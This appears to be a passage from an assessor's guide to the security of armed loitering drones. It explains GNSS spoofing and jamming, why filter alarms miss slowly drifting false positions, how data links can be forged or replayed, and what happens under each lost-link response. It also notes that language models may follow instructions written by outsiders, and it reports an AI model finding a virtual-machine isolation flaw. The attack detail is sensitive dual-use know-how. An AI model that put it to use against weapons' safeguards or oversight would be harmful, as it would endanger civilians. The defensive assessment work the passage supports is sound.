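The example drone's satellite receiver supplies the position that the flight code checks before an attack. It may also supply the time, which the code compares with the mission's time limit. It may supply the drone's height too, which the drone can use to calculate its distance to a target. An enemy who falsifies the receiver's output can undermine several safeguards at once without going near the drone.

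### From travel times to a position

Each navigation satellite broadcasts its location and the time at which the signal left it. The receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get a distance. Its own clock is slightly wrong, which adds the same error to every distance:

measured distance = true distance + c × b

Here c is the speed of light and b is the clock error. The receiver must find three coordinates and b, so it needs at least four satellites. Light travels about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so anyone who can shift the apparent arrival times even slightly can change the calculated position by a long way.

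GPS is the American system, and GNSS is the general term for GPS and its counterparts, such as Europe's Galileo. GPS satellites send an encrypted signal for military users and an open one for everyone else. Bhatti and Humphreys explain in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* that the open signal is easy to fake because it has no encryption or authentication, public documents specify its structure, and most of its data is predictable. It is also so faint that a transmitter on the ground can easily drown it out. Wesson and Humphreys (2013), in *Hacking Drones*, compare it to the light of a 50-watt bulb 22,000 kilometres away.

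### Jamming and spoofing

Jamming is easier to notice than spoofing, but it can still kill people. In May 2012 a 150-kilogram Camcopter drone crashed into its own control station in South Korea, killing an engineer and wounding two operators. Wesson and Humphreys think North Korean jamming most likely set off the chain of events, which also included operator errors.

A crew can also miss a loss of signal if the equipment hides it. Bhatti and Humphreys describe how the GPS antenna cable of the cruise ship Royal Majesty came loose in 1995, soon after the ship left Bermuda. The GPS unit switched to estimating the position from compass and speed, and neither the crew nor the autopilot detected the change. The ship was 31 kilometres off course when it ran aground near Nantucket. An assessor can test a weapon for the same flaw by disconnecting its antenna on a bench and checking whether the flight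 code reacts.

Crude spoofing often starts with a short outage, as the receiver loses the real signals and locks onto the false ones. The outage is an ambiguous warning, because drones also lose satellite signals between tall buildings. *Tractor Beam* (Noh, Kwon and colleagues, 2019), a study of consumer drones, found that some models wait for a signal and then accept whatever returns. Before accepting a returning signal, a weapon should compare the new position with its inertial estimate.

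### How the filter blends satellite and inertial data

The inertial unit receives no radio signals, so false ones cannot affect it, but its errors build up over time. If its acceleration measurement is off by a constant a, its position estimate is off by ½ × a × t² after t seconds. An acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared leads to a position error of 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. Position estimates from satellite navigation fluctuate by a few metres but do not drift.

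A Kalman filter is software that combines the two. It predicts the position from the inertial readings and then moves the prediction part of the way towards the satellite position:

new estimate = prediction + K × (satellite position − prediction)

K lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the filter gives more weight to the satellite data. Engineers call the difference in brackets the innovation. The survey *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026) describes it as the typical measure for detecting spoofing with inertial sensors.

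### The White Sands trial

On 19 June 2012, researchers from the University of Texas showed at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico that false signals could make a drone fly towards the ground. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the target as a Hornet Mini, a ten-pound drone of a kind that police forces used. It was hovering at about 60 feet when a transmitter 620 metres away began sending signals that made it appear to be rising. The autopilot descended to compensate, and a safety pilot had to take over.

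The Hornet Mini measured its height with an altimeter and ignored the height reported by GPS. But its filter still used GPS vertical speed to predict the next height, which let the false data in. An assessor who checked only the source of the height reading would have cleared this drone, so it is better to identify every satellite value that enters the filter.

The trial showed that the attack was possible under favourable conditions. The drone was hovering at a known place and relied on civil GPS. Shepard and colleagues say it was in its "stock" configuration, while Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012) calls it unprotected and the conditions ideal. The researchers also found that making a drone crash was not difficult, but steering it precisely was hard because the attacker must know its true position from moment to moment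 and anticipate the autopilot's reactions.

Two years later the group turned the demonstration into a theory. *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) defines capture as gaining the ability to eventually dictate a drone's own estimates of its position and velocity. Overt spoofing makes no attempt to avoid detection. Covert spoofing tries to escape notice by both the GPS receiver and the drone's navigation filter, which may compare GPS with other sensors. Noh and colleagues object that the 2014 model of a drone was too simple, since real drones may stop using GPS when it disagrees with their inertial sensors. The objection is fair, but this check only protects a drone that performs it well.

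### Iran's claim about the drone it took in 2011

In December 2011 Iran obtained a CIA RQ-170 Sentinel surveillance drone with little visible damage. An Iranian engineer said in an interview that Iran had jammed the drone's control links and then used false coordinates to make it land in Iran instead of at its base in Afghanistan. Shepard and colleagues call the claims "highly questionable" because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals. The review *On GPS spoofing of aerial platforms* describes the circumstances of the capture as unverified.

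Some experts have suggested that the method could have worked if the drone fell back on civil signals when it lost the military ones, but nobody has shown publicly that the drone did this. An assessor can still check which source a weapon uses when its well-protected receiver fails, because the weapon is only as secure as that source.

### What the filter's alarm catches

Suppose the example drone's filter expects innovations of about 3 metres in each horizontal direction. To judge a new satellite position, it calculates

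score = (east difference / 3)² + (north difference / 3)²

If the errors are random and follow a bell curve, 99% of genuine positions score below 9.21, so the designers set the filter to reject anything above that. A jump of 30 metres to the east scores (30 / 3)² = 100 and is ignored, while a jump of 9 metres scores 9 and passes.

The threshold also rejects 1% of genuine positions, or about 36 an hour at one per second, so a drone that abandoned its mission after a single rejection would be useless. The 3DR Solo, one of the drones Noh and colleagues examined, compares its GPS speed with its inertial speed ten times a second and stops using GPS only after more than ten mismatches.

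### Errors that arrive slowly

The alarm cannot measure how far the drone's estimated position is from its true position, and no threshold can fix this. Each prediction starts from an estimate influenced by earlier satellite positions, so the innovation measures only how far the newest satellite position departs from recent ones.

If a filter has K = 0.5 and a fault or an enemy shifts the reported position 1 metre east with every update, the innovation settles at 2 metres, because the filter corrects its estimate by half the innovation each time. The score is then (2 / 3)² = 0.44, which is too low to trigger the alarm, even though the drone's estimated position is off by about 100 metres after 100 updates. A threshold low enough to catch a score of 0.44 would reject about 80% of valid position reports.

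Checking many position updates together works better than checking each one alone, because random errors tend to cancel out while a constant offset does not. The average of 100 independent errors of 3 metres is typically only about 0.3 metres, so a constant offset of 2 metres stands out. *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (Panda and Guo, 2025) tested a detector that tracks changes over time in a learned model's assessment of the flight, and found that it outperformed conventional detectors. Such methods force an attacker to shift the position more slowly, which reduces the error that can build up in a munition's 20-minute flight, although they set no fixed limit on it.

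*Black-box Stealthy GPS Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2024) shows that false GPS data alone can push a quadcopter arbitrarily far off course without triggering any anomaly detector, and that the attacker doesn't need a model of the drone. The result assumes that the drone has GPS and inertial sensors, and that its flight controller quickly brings a disturbed flight back towards the undisturbed one, a property engineers normally want. Intuitively, the attack works because inertial sensors measure changes in motion, so they can't distinguish steady flight on the wrong course from steady flight on the right one.

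Extra sensors of the same kind add little, because false signals that fool one GPS unit would also fool a second, a common-mode failure. Bhatti and Humphreys used false GPS signals to take control of a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, and showed that an attacker can disguise the deception as a slowly changing ocean current. Even the best combination of compass, speed log and a model of the ship would not reliably reveal a subtle attack in time. Backup systems deal with breakdowns, they write, but "fraud is different from faults". Wind could similarly hide an attack on a drone that compares its airspeed with its speed over the ground.

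Drones that check their positions against each other can also miss a false signal if it shifts the whole group by the same amount. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) calls this a structural blind spot and turns to "absolute anchors" as a defence, which are measurements tied to the ground rather than to satellites or other drones.

### What the remedies cost and how they fail

| Remedy | Main cost | How it fails |
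|---|---|---|
| Encrypted military signals | Restricted receivers, and secret keys that crews must load and protect | Jamming; a fallback to civil signals |
| Directional antennas, which can tell where a signal comes from | Extra hardware, weight and money | Strong interference, or transmitters in several directions |
| Authenticated civil signals | Little for the drone's owner, but the satellite operator must provide them | Jamming; rebroadcast genuine signals; delay between checks |
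| Matching camera images to stored maps | A camera, computing power and up-to-date maps | Cloud, darkness, snow, featureless or altered ground; a corrupted map |
| Better inertial units | Price and weight | Drift, which is slower but never stops |

The first three methods in the table protect the satellite signal, while the other two let the drone navigate without it for a time. In 2012 Shepard and colleagues expected authenticated civil signals to take at least several more years, and Galileo has since introduced them. The proposals of that time would have checked each signal every five minutes, and a drone flying at 50 metres a second covers 15 kilometres between checks. Simple monitors of signal strength cost less than anything in the table, but *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) rates such checks as ineffective against stealthy spoofing.

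An inertial unit's position error grows with the square of time, so a unit ten times as accurate takes only about three times as long to reach the same error.

Map matching is the most attractive independent reference for the example drone, which already has a camera, and it appears to be the remedy spreading fastest in Ukraine. Russia has equipped its Geran attack drones to compare the ground with stored images, according to *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026), which draws on Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president. *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground* (Stanovych, 2026) adds that Russia is studying navigation by the Earth's magnetic field.

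Map matching depends on what the camera can see, so darkness can weaken it. Beskrestnov warned that mass night attacks by camera-guided drones might force Ukraine to turn off lights, starting with those on roads. If smoke covers the ground, the example drone loses both its recogniser and its position reference, because both rely on the camera.

### Stray drones in the Baltic

In 2026, Ukrainian drones heading for Russian ports repeatedly ended up in NATO countries. In *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), OSW describes the first cases, in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia that March, and considers Russian electronic warfare the likely cause. On 7 May two drones crossed from Russia into Latvia, and one exploded at an oil depot near Rēzekne. In *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, Höller (2026) puts the site 40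 kilometres from the border. The tanks were empty and nobody was hurt, but within a week Latvia's defence minister and then its prime minister had resigned. On one night in November, at least four more drones entered Baltic airspace (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*).

Lithuania counted 36 Russian spoofing transmitters in May 2026, up from three at the start of 2025, with a reach of 450 kilometres (Livingstone, *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO*, 2026). A map from 3 November, reproduced in Militarnyi's *From the Baltic to the Black Sea* (2026), shows disruption along almost all of NATO's eastern flank.

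It is less certain that Russia steered the drones to where they landed. Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia had diverted them deliberately, but Ukraine had just hit a friendly country and had reason to blame someone else. Reuters' *Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026) quotes a Swedish military source who said Ukraine deliberately flew its drones close to the Baltic border to use it as a shield, which Ukraine denies. In May a Ukrainian military source said an investigation into how Russia was causing the deviations was still under way. UNDEF's *Varios drones ucranianos impactaron en tres estados bálticos, ¿Rusia los redirigió?* points out that small navigation errors can also grow over flights of up to 1,000 kilometres.

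The Texas experiments fit a middle position. Russia probably did not choose the oil depot, because precise steering is hard, but pushing drones roughly westward takes much less control. Attacks on drone navigation also fail more often than their news coverage implies. According to the German foundation KAS, Ukraine has launched hundreds of long-range drones towards north-western Russia, and relatively few have strayed into neighbouring countries.

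An owner may never learn who misdirected a weapon, because the source of interference can be hard to establish. Katola (2026) reports in *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* that after strong GPS disruption around Stockholm in late November 2026, a Danish naval officer pointed to Russia, while an analyst pointed to a ship with its tracker switched off. Sweden's transport agency saw no sign of a natural cause but would not name a country without evidence.

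### Geographic limits

A geographic limit is a rule in the flight code that allows attacks only inside a set area. Commanders rely on such limits to keep weapons away from towns and borders. But the code checks the drone's estimated position, so any error in the estimate shifts the area where the drone can actually attack.

Suppose the permitted area is a square 10 kilometres wide, and the drone's estimate of its own position is 6 kilometres too far east. When the drone is above a village 4 kilometres west of the square, it appears to be 2 kilometres inside, and the code permits an attack. Over the easternmost 6 kilometres of the square, the code would block an attack. Checking the target's position instead doesn't help, because the drone calculates it by adding a direction and a distance to its own estimated position.

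Planners can allow for position errors by shrinking the area. If the drone can be wrong by up to 500 metres without an alarm, a margin of that width on every side reduces the square to 9 by 9 kilometres, which removes 19% of its area. The margin has to be wider without satellites. After ten minutes, the inertial error of 1.8 kilometres calculated earlier leaves only 41% of the square.

Bhatti and Humphreys use integrity risk, the probability that the position error exceeds a stated limit without an alarm. This is a better measure than the filter's own estimate of its uncertainty, which will be too small if the filter has accepted false signals, and that is when the margin matters. An assessor should ask for the integrity risk under deliberate attack as well as in ordinary faults.

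An enemy can also use the limit to stop a weapon. Noh and colleagues cite a 2015 demonstration in which Huang and Yang forced a DJI drone to land by making it appear to be in a no-fly zone. For an armed drone, a forced landing is usually safer than a strike on the wrong village, unless the drone lands intact where the enemy can collect it.

Russian drones that lose their targets over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen to be, according to Beskrestnov in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv* (Stanovych, 2026). A weapon with a geographic limit must instead hold back when its position is in doubt. Shepard and colleagues proposed a laboratory test for civil drones in which a navigation system faces four standard spoofing scenarios and passes each one if it is unaffected or detects the attack. Their proposal covered drones over 18 pounds and would have exempted the Hornet Mini. An armed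 drone that detects spoofing should pass only if it also withholds its attack until a source independent of the satellites has confirmed its position.

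## Securing the data links and planning for their loss

A drone that detects a possible error in its position can alert its operator, who may recognise a road or a river in the video and order it to break off. The video and the order travel by radio, and an enemy can intercept, imitate or jam the signals. An assessor should therefore check how well the links resist attack and what the weapon does when they fail, because an enemy can often choose when that happens.

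### What the links carry

The example drone exchanges several kinds of message with its ground station, and drones working as a group also exchange messages with each other. In the table, replay means recording a genuine message and sending it again later.

| Traffic | Jamming | Eavesdropping | Replay | Forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | An abort order never arrives | Reveals what the operator intends | Permission for an earlier attack takes effect again | The enemy redirects the drone or approves a strike |
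| Video | The operator cannot see what the drone is about to hit | The enemy sees what the crew is watching | Old footage hides a change in the scene | The operator approves a target that is not there |
| Target data | The drone searches with outdated information | Targets learn that they should move | The drone searches a place the target has left | The drone searches a place the enemy chose |
| Position and status reports | The crew loses track of the drone | Reveals where the drone is | The drone seems not to have moved | The crew believes a diverted drone is on course |
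| Messages between weapons | Two drones strike the same target | Reveals how the group divides its work | An old report of a destroyed target protects a new one | One false report misleads the whole group |

The example drone attacks unless it receives an abort order, so that order is the most critical message. An enemy who jams it removes the last human check without breaking any code.

### Encryption, authentication and freshness

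Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right secret key can read it. This defeats eavesdropping, but it doesn't prove who sent the message, and with some methods an enemy can alter a message without being able to read it. Authentication closes that gap. The station and the drone share a key K, and for each message m the station calculates a short tag:

tag = F(K, n, m)

Here n is the message's number, and F is a function whose result nobody can predict without K. The drone repeats the calculation and discards the message if the tags differ.

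A recorded message still has a valid tag, so the drone also needs a freshness check. If the last command it accepted was number 412, it ignores any command numbered 412 or lower. An enemy might still jam command 413 at the drone, record it elsewhere and transmit it ten minutes later, when permission to attack is out of date. Commands therefore need an expiry time too, and the drone needs a reliable clock to enforce it. If that clock is set by the satellite receiver, someone who spoofs the receiver may be able to make the drone accept an expired command.

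None of these measures stops jamming, because they only sort the messages that arrive. They can help a jammer slightly, since the drone discards a whole message if noise has changed even one bit that its error correction cannot repair. They also don't hide that somebody is transmitting, so an enemy may still be able to locate the ground station.

### Insurgents who watched American drone video

In December 2008 US forces in Iraq captured a militant whose laptop contained video from American drones, and in July 2009 they found more on other militants' laptops. IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* story, reports that militants intercepted the video with cheap commercial software. Officials had no evidence that anyone had taken control of a drone. The Pentagon had known about the weakness for years but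 assumed that local adversaries would not know how to exploit it. Adding encryption would also have delayed the Predator and raised its price.

In *Intercepting Predator Video*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier defended the decision to leave the drone's video unencrypted. He wrote that the command link had always been encrypted, and that encrypting the video would have required keys for many soldiers and allies with different security clearances. He argued that a soldier whose key failed would lose the picture when he needed it, while militants learned little from random clips. Schneier later called this a guess, since he lacked the information for a full analysis. One reader objected that local fighters recognise their own buildings without a map, and another that the feed also included position data.

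Schneier's argument is weaker for the example drone. Few people need its video, so managing the keys is easier. If the video also shows the recogniser's boxes and labels, an enemy who watches it can see which decoys work.

The repair took much longer than the first announcement implied. *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009) quotes an anonymous defence official who said on 17 December 2009 that the problem had been "taken care of". In October 2012, however, more than half of the Predators and Reapers were reportedly still sending unencrypted video, and *Majority of US drones still openly broadcasting secret video* cites a source who did not expect the whole fleet to be refitted before 2014. When a manufacturer reports that it has fixed a flaw, the assessor should ask how many aircraft have received the fix.

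### MAVLink and authentication that is off by default

MAVLink is a protocol, a shared set of message formats, that many drones and ground stations use to exchange commands and status reports. The open-source autopilot PX4 uses it. On 31 March 2026 CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, warned in *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026) that an attacker with access to the MAVLink interface could run commands of their choice on PX4 without cryptographic authentication. The advisory lists the defence industry among the affected sectors.

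MAVLink does not require authentication by default, according to GCVE's vulnerability record *CVE-2026-1579* (2026). When message signing is turned on, PX4 rejects unsigned messages. The record rates the possible technical impact as "total" but lists no known exploitation.

A manufacturer could therefore truthfully say that its drone supports signed messages even if every drone it delivers accepts unsigned ones. The assessor should test a delivered drone, in the configuration that crews will use, by sending it a harmless unsigned message and confirming that the drone ignores it. The assessor should also ask whether each drone has its own key. If the whole fleet shares one, an enemy who extracts it from a captured drone can sign commands to all the others.

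### A secure link to an insecure network

A valid tag shows only that the sender had the key. An intruder who takes over a computer at the ground station can send false orders with valid tags, so the assessor must also examine the network behind the transmitter.

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is one such network. It connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders, and its applications include drone operations. The defence company Anduril won a $100 million contract to build the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and others. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, an Army technology official, wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat the prototype as "very high risk" because an adversary could probably gain lasting access undetected.

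*Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, reports that any authorised user could open every application and all data, whatever their clearance, and that the system kept no log of what they did. The platform also hosted outside applications that had not passed an Army security assessment. One had 25 high-severity flaws, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment.

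Anduril called the memo an "outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, but that statement does not cover the outside applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, described the memo as part of a process for finding and reducing such weaknesses. Collins (2025) reported that the Army had resolved the risks.

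Later accounts support the claim that security has improved, although they also rely mostly on Army officials. In Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (August 2026), officials said every application now goes through code scans and a technical review before it joins the platform. During one test, monitoring tools detected an application behaving unusually and automatically quarantined it. In a large exercise in California, connection problems temporarily cut some soldiers off from parts of the platform, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use their tablets.

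Automatic quarantine creates a risk of its own for an armed drone. If the software isolates the application that relays abort orders, the drone can't receive them, just as if an enemy had jammed its link. The assessor should find out which applications relay those orders and what happens when each one stops.

### How strong a nearby jammer is

Engineers compare signal strengths in decibels (dB), which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of their ratio. A signal 10 times as strong as another is 10 dB stronger, one 100 times as strong is 20 dB stronger, and one 1,000 times as strong is 30 dB stronger.

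In free space, with no ground or obstacles in the way, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance. If the operator and the jammer use equal power and equal antennas, then at the drone

jammer's strength / operator's strength = (operator's distance / jammer's distance)²

If the operator is 10 kilometres away and the jammer is 1 kilometre away, the jammer's signal arrives 10² = 100 times (20 dB) stronger.

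The operator can make up for this by spreading each message over a much wider frequency band than it needs, in a pattern that depends on a shared secret. The drone uses the same pattern to recombine the signal, while the jammer's noise stays spread out. The gain is roughly the width of the band used divided by the width needed. A factor of 1,000 gives 30 dB, which leaves a margin of 30 − 20 = 10 dB before other losses. The receiver needs part of that margin to read the message reliably.

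The margin shrinks as the drone flies towards the enemy. At 20 kilometres from the operator and 500 metres from the jammer, the ratio is 40² = 1,600, or about 32 dB, and the link falls 2 dB short. A jammer with ten times the operator's power would use up the original 10 dB margin even at the original distances. A claim that a link is "jam-resistant" therefore means little unless the manufacturer states the distances and powers it assumed.

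Frequency hopping offers similar protection. The two radios switch channels in an agreed order, so an attacker who doesn't know the order has to divide the jamming power among all the channels.

Video is harder to protect than commands because it carries far more data. If it carries 500 times as much, spreading it over the same band yields only a twofold gain (3 dB). The distances are more favourable, since the receiver is now the ground station. If a jammer 1 kilometre beyond the front in the example, 9 kilometres from the station, transmits at the same power as the drone, its signal arrives only (10 / 9)² ≈ 1.2 times as strong as the video, which leaves a margin of about 2 dB. But a jammer on a truck can easily have ten times the power of a small drone's transmitter, which would leave the video link about 8 dB short.

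In *Eyewitness to war*, Paul Schwennesen found that Russian noise jamming in Ukraine was far more effective than systematic spoofing of control links. He wrote that interference with those links had not broken Ukraine's small-drone force, but that video remained an acute weakness for both sides.

### Satellite links that failed without an enemy

A satellite link lets crews control drones far beyond the range of a ground radio, but many drones may then depend on one company's network. *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026) reports that a global outage of Starlink's satellite internet service in August 2025 left two dozen uncrewed US Navy boats drifting off California and stopped their test for almost an hour.

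Starlink had also performed poorly in April 2025, when Navy testers tried to control several boats and flying drones at once. In their report, the testers also blamed radios and network equipment from two other companies, so a different satellite provider would not have fixed every problem. The provider can also cut off service deliberately. Reuters had earlier reported that Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, unexpectedly switched off Starlink for Ukrainian troops as they tried to retake territory.

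Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, whom Jeans interviewed, thinks the benefits of a cheap service available everywhere outweigh the risk of an outage. That is reasonable for a boat that can drift safely for an hour. An armed drone in the air cannot stop and wait, so the harm an outage does depends on what its makers programmed it to do when the link fails. If the makers offer a backup link, the assessor should check that it does not share satellites, ground equipment or a supplier with the main one.

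### Four ways to respond to a lost link

Lost-link behaviour is a design decision, and the enemy can trigger whatever the designers chose by jamming the link.

| Response | What an enemy gains by forcing it |
|---|---|
| Return | The attack ends without a shot, and observers who follow the drone may find its crew |
| Land | The enemy may capture the drone, including its keys and recogniser, and civilians may find the warhead |
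| Wait | The drone uses up its battery while it circles within reach of guns |
| Continue the attack | The operator can no longer stop a strike on a decoy or a civilian vehicle |

Returning is usually the safest response for a reusable surveillance drone, but the crew of a loitering munition may not want a live warhead flying back to them. Returning also requires a reliable position, so an enemy who spoofs satellite navigation while jamming the link can make the drone fly "home" to the wrong place. A drone that lands should first erase its keys and sensitive data, and Shrestha and colleagues note that some emergency procedures include this step.

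Waiting is useful during short interruptions, but the drone needs another rule for when its battery runs low. Designers might have the example drone wait for two minutes and then ditch in an empty area that planners have chosen in advance. The assessor should test the whole sequence, including reconnection. Shrestha and colleagues describe how an attacker can use jamming to break the connection between a drone and its controller, and then connect their own controller. A drone that has lost contact must therefore authenticate the operator again before it accepts any commands.

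Continuing the attack after the link is lost is the most dangerous response if the operator was supposed to act as a safeguard. The danger is much greater when the drone is still searching for anything that looks like a radar truck than when the operator has already chosen a particular truck and the drone only has to finish its dive.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the original Directive 3000.09, required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they would not choose new targets after losing communications. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets an operator has selected, so the rule did not cover weapons like the example drone. The version that replaced it, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), does not include the sentence setting this requirement in its policy section.

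The omission matters less than it might seem, because under the 2023 definitions a weapon that can choose its own targets after losing contact counts as autonomous, and most such weapons need approval from senior officials. The 2012 version also allowed senior officials to approve exceptions. Neither version bans the fourth response outright, and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, stresses that US policy does not require a human in the loop.

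Human Rights Watch (2023) also criticised the deletion of words about losing control of a weapon to "unauthorized parties". The new text still requires designers to guard against unauthorised parties interfering with a weapon, so it covers hijacked links.

The 2023 directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can intervene and end engagements before unacceptable damage occurs, even if the weapon fails. It lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. If a manufacturer calls a drone operator-supervised, the assessor should therefore ask how the operator can stop it while an enemy is jamming the link.

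### Requiring permission instead of an order to stop

Jamming can prevent a strike or make one harder to stop, depending on what the weapon does when it receives no message. If the example drone attacks unless it receives an abort order, jamming keeps its operator from calling off the attack, but if it attacks only while it has current permission, jamming prevents the attack.

Suppose the ground station sends a fresh, authenticated permission to strike every second, and each one lasts 30 seconds. If jamming blocks nine messages out of ten at random, the chance that 30 in a row fail is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so the drone will usually keep its permission. Real interference tends to come in long bursts, which makes a 30-second gap more likely. A longer permission lasts through more interruptions, but it also lets a drone strike for longer after losing contact.

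Like strict sensor checks, this rule causes some missions to fail, because any enemy with a strong enough jammer can stop them, and commanders may want to loosen it. If they extend the permission to cover the whole flight, the drone again needs no contact at all, so the assessor should record which duration the testers used.

### Can autonomy replace the link?

Supporters of greater autonomy argue that it avoids the weaknesses of data links by removing the need for them. If a weapon needs no link, an enemy cannot use one to jam it, send it forged commands or replay old ones. The weapon does not stop when a satellite service fails, and it can keep its radio silent, which makes the weapon and its crew harder to find. These are real advantages for a short flight against a target that an operator has already identified.

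But without a link, operators cannot recall a weapon if a ceasefire begins or a school bus drives into the search area. They also cannot correct its target data or alert it that an enemy has spoofed its position. One of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, repeated in the 2023 directive, calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. Onboard software could do this only for problems it can detect.

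Without the link, the drone still relies on its camera and its position estimate, and an enemy who can no longer jam its commands has more reason to feed false data to both. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 report for the UN's disarmament research institute, Kerstin Vignard warns that a flaw shared by all weapons of a class might go unnoticed for longer when operators are further removed from them.

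Autonomy therefore overcomes jamming but not deception, and it makes mistakes harder to stop. The case for it is strongest when the flight is short, the area contains few civilians and the target is hard to confuse with anything else. Designers can also let a drone navigate, search and return without contact while still requiring current permission to strike.

### Control through a fibre-optic cable

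A third option is to connect the drone to its operator by cable. The drone unwinds a thin glass fibre as it flies, and the fibre carries commands and video as light. There is no radio signal to jam, and an expert quoted by Forces News says tapping the cable would be technically very difficult. The operator keeps a clear picture and can break off the attack until the last moment.

Russia adopted fibre-optic drones on a large scale in 2024. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says they helped make Ukraine's position in Russia's Kursk region unsustainable before Ukrainian forces withdrew in March 2025. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Ukraine's commander-in-chief said his country was still only "catching up" in this type of drone. RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) reports that some cables have reached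 50 kilometres and that Hezbollah is now adopting the weapon.

The main drawback of fibre is its weight. Samuel Bendett of the Center for a New American Security told the think tank CEPA that the spool makes a drone larger, heavier and slower, and so easier to shoot down. A 10-kilometre reel weighs 1.5 kilograms, according to Forces News. If the example drone circled at 50 metres a second for 20 minutes, it would unwind 60 kilometres of fibre, weighing 9 kilograms at that rate. Fibre therefore suits a drone that flies fairly directly to its target better than one that waits over an area.

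The cable can also break. Euromaidan Press (2025) describes fibres severed by other drones crossing their path, and reports that most systems now add a radio link as a backup. An enemy who cuts the fibre can then jam that radio or, if its messages lack authentication, send forged commands through it. The assessor should cut the cable during a test flight, jam the backup, and check whether the drone refrains from firing.

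## Checking the autonomy code and the learned models

If the example drone holds fire after losing its cable and its radio, it does so because of a few lines of flight code. An enemy who can change those lines, or corrupt the memory they read, does not need to attack the link. The assessor therefore has to examine the software, and the right method depends on the kind of software.

A reviewer can look for faults in ordinary code, such as flight control, device drivers and route planning, by reading it, but nobody can find a fault in a learned model, such as the recogniser, by reading its millions of numbers. The model can give a wrong answer even when all the code around it works correctly. Language models and vision-language models (which accept images as well as text) are also learned, but developers direct them with written instructions, so they may also follow instructions that somebody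 else wrote. The example drone has no such model, though a later version might use one to plan its search.

### How a small memory error reaches the controls

A program keeps its working data in a row of numbered memory cells. In languages such as C and C++, the programmer must keep each item within its own cells. Suppose a driver in the example drone reserves 8 cells for a status message and copies in whatever arrives. A message of 12 values fills those 8 cells and overwrites the next 4, an error called an overflow. If those 4 cells hold the western edge of the permitted area, the message moves that edge. If they hold the location of the computer's next instruction, the sender may be able to choose what the computer does. Another common memory error is "use after free", in which one part of a program keeps writing to memory that it has already given up to another part.

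Both errors turned up in PX4, the open-source autopilot, in 2026. The alert feed CraftedSignal lists an overflow in the driver for one accessory that could crash the whole autopilot process. A September record published by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident centre, describes a use-after-free error in the temperature calibration that can corrupt unrelated data. Neither component steers the aircraft. An attacker would already need access to the drone's internal wiring or command line to exploit these flaws, so they are mainly useful for extending an intrusion.

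A compromised minor component can do serious damage when all components share the same memory and permissions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes testers who broke into an unprotected quadcopter through its video camera, overwrote the keys that protected its command link, and flew it back to their own base. Surve and colleagues reviewed 89 studies on humanoid robot security and found that weaknesses cluster where subsystems connect, but only a few of the studies followed an attack from one subsystem into another.

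Flaws are also common in parsers, the routines that convert incoming data into a form a program can use. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) attributes about 80% of the vulnerabilities in the main public catalogue to parsing. An assessor can ask, for each input in the table, which parser reads it, who wrote that parser and in what language.

### Isolation

Isolation means dividing the software into partitions that cannot access each other's memory and can communicate only through a few permitted channels. The kernel, the program that controls access to memory and hardware, enforces the boundaries.

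Suppose programmers leave one exploitable flaw in every 2,000 lines of code. A drone whose 100,000 lines run as a single program then has 50 flaws that might let an attacker reach the controls. If isolation leaves only 20,000 lines that can affect the controls, the number falls to 10. An attacker can still use the other 40 flaws, for example to disable the camera.

A single error in the isolating software can open every partition and remove this benefit. In 2026 an AI model found such an error in a virtual machine monitor, a program that keeps several operating systems apart on one computer. The error let software inside one virtual machine write to the host computer's memory, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The monitor's developers had used a language that normally prevents memory errors, but code that interacts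 with hardware has to bypass that protection in places. The AI model failed to use the flaw to take over the host, although crashing the host would have been easy.

### HACMS: an attack on a helicopter in flight

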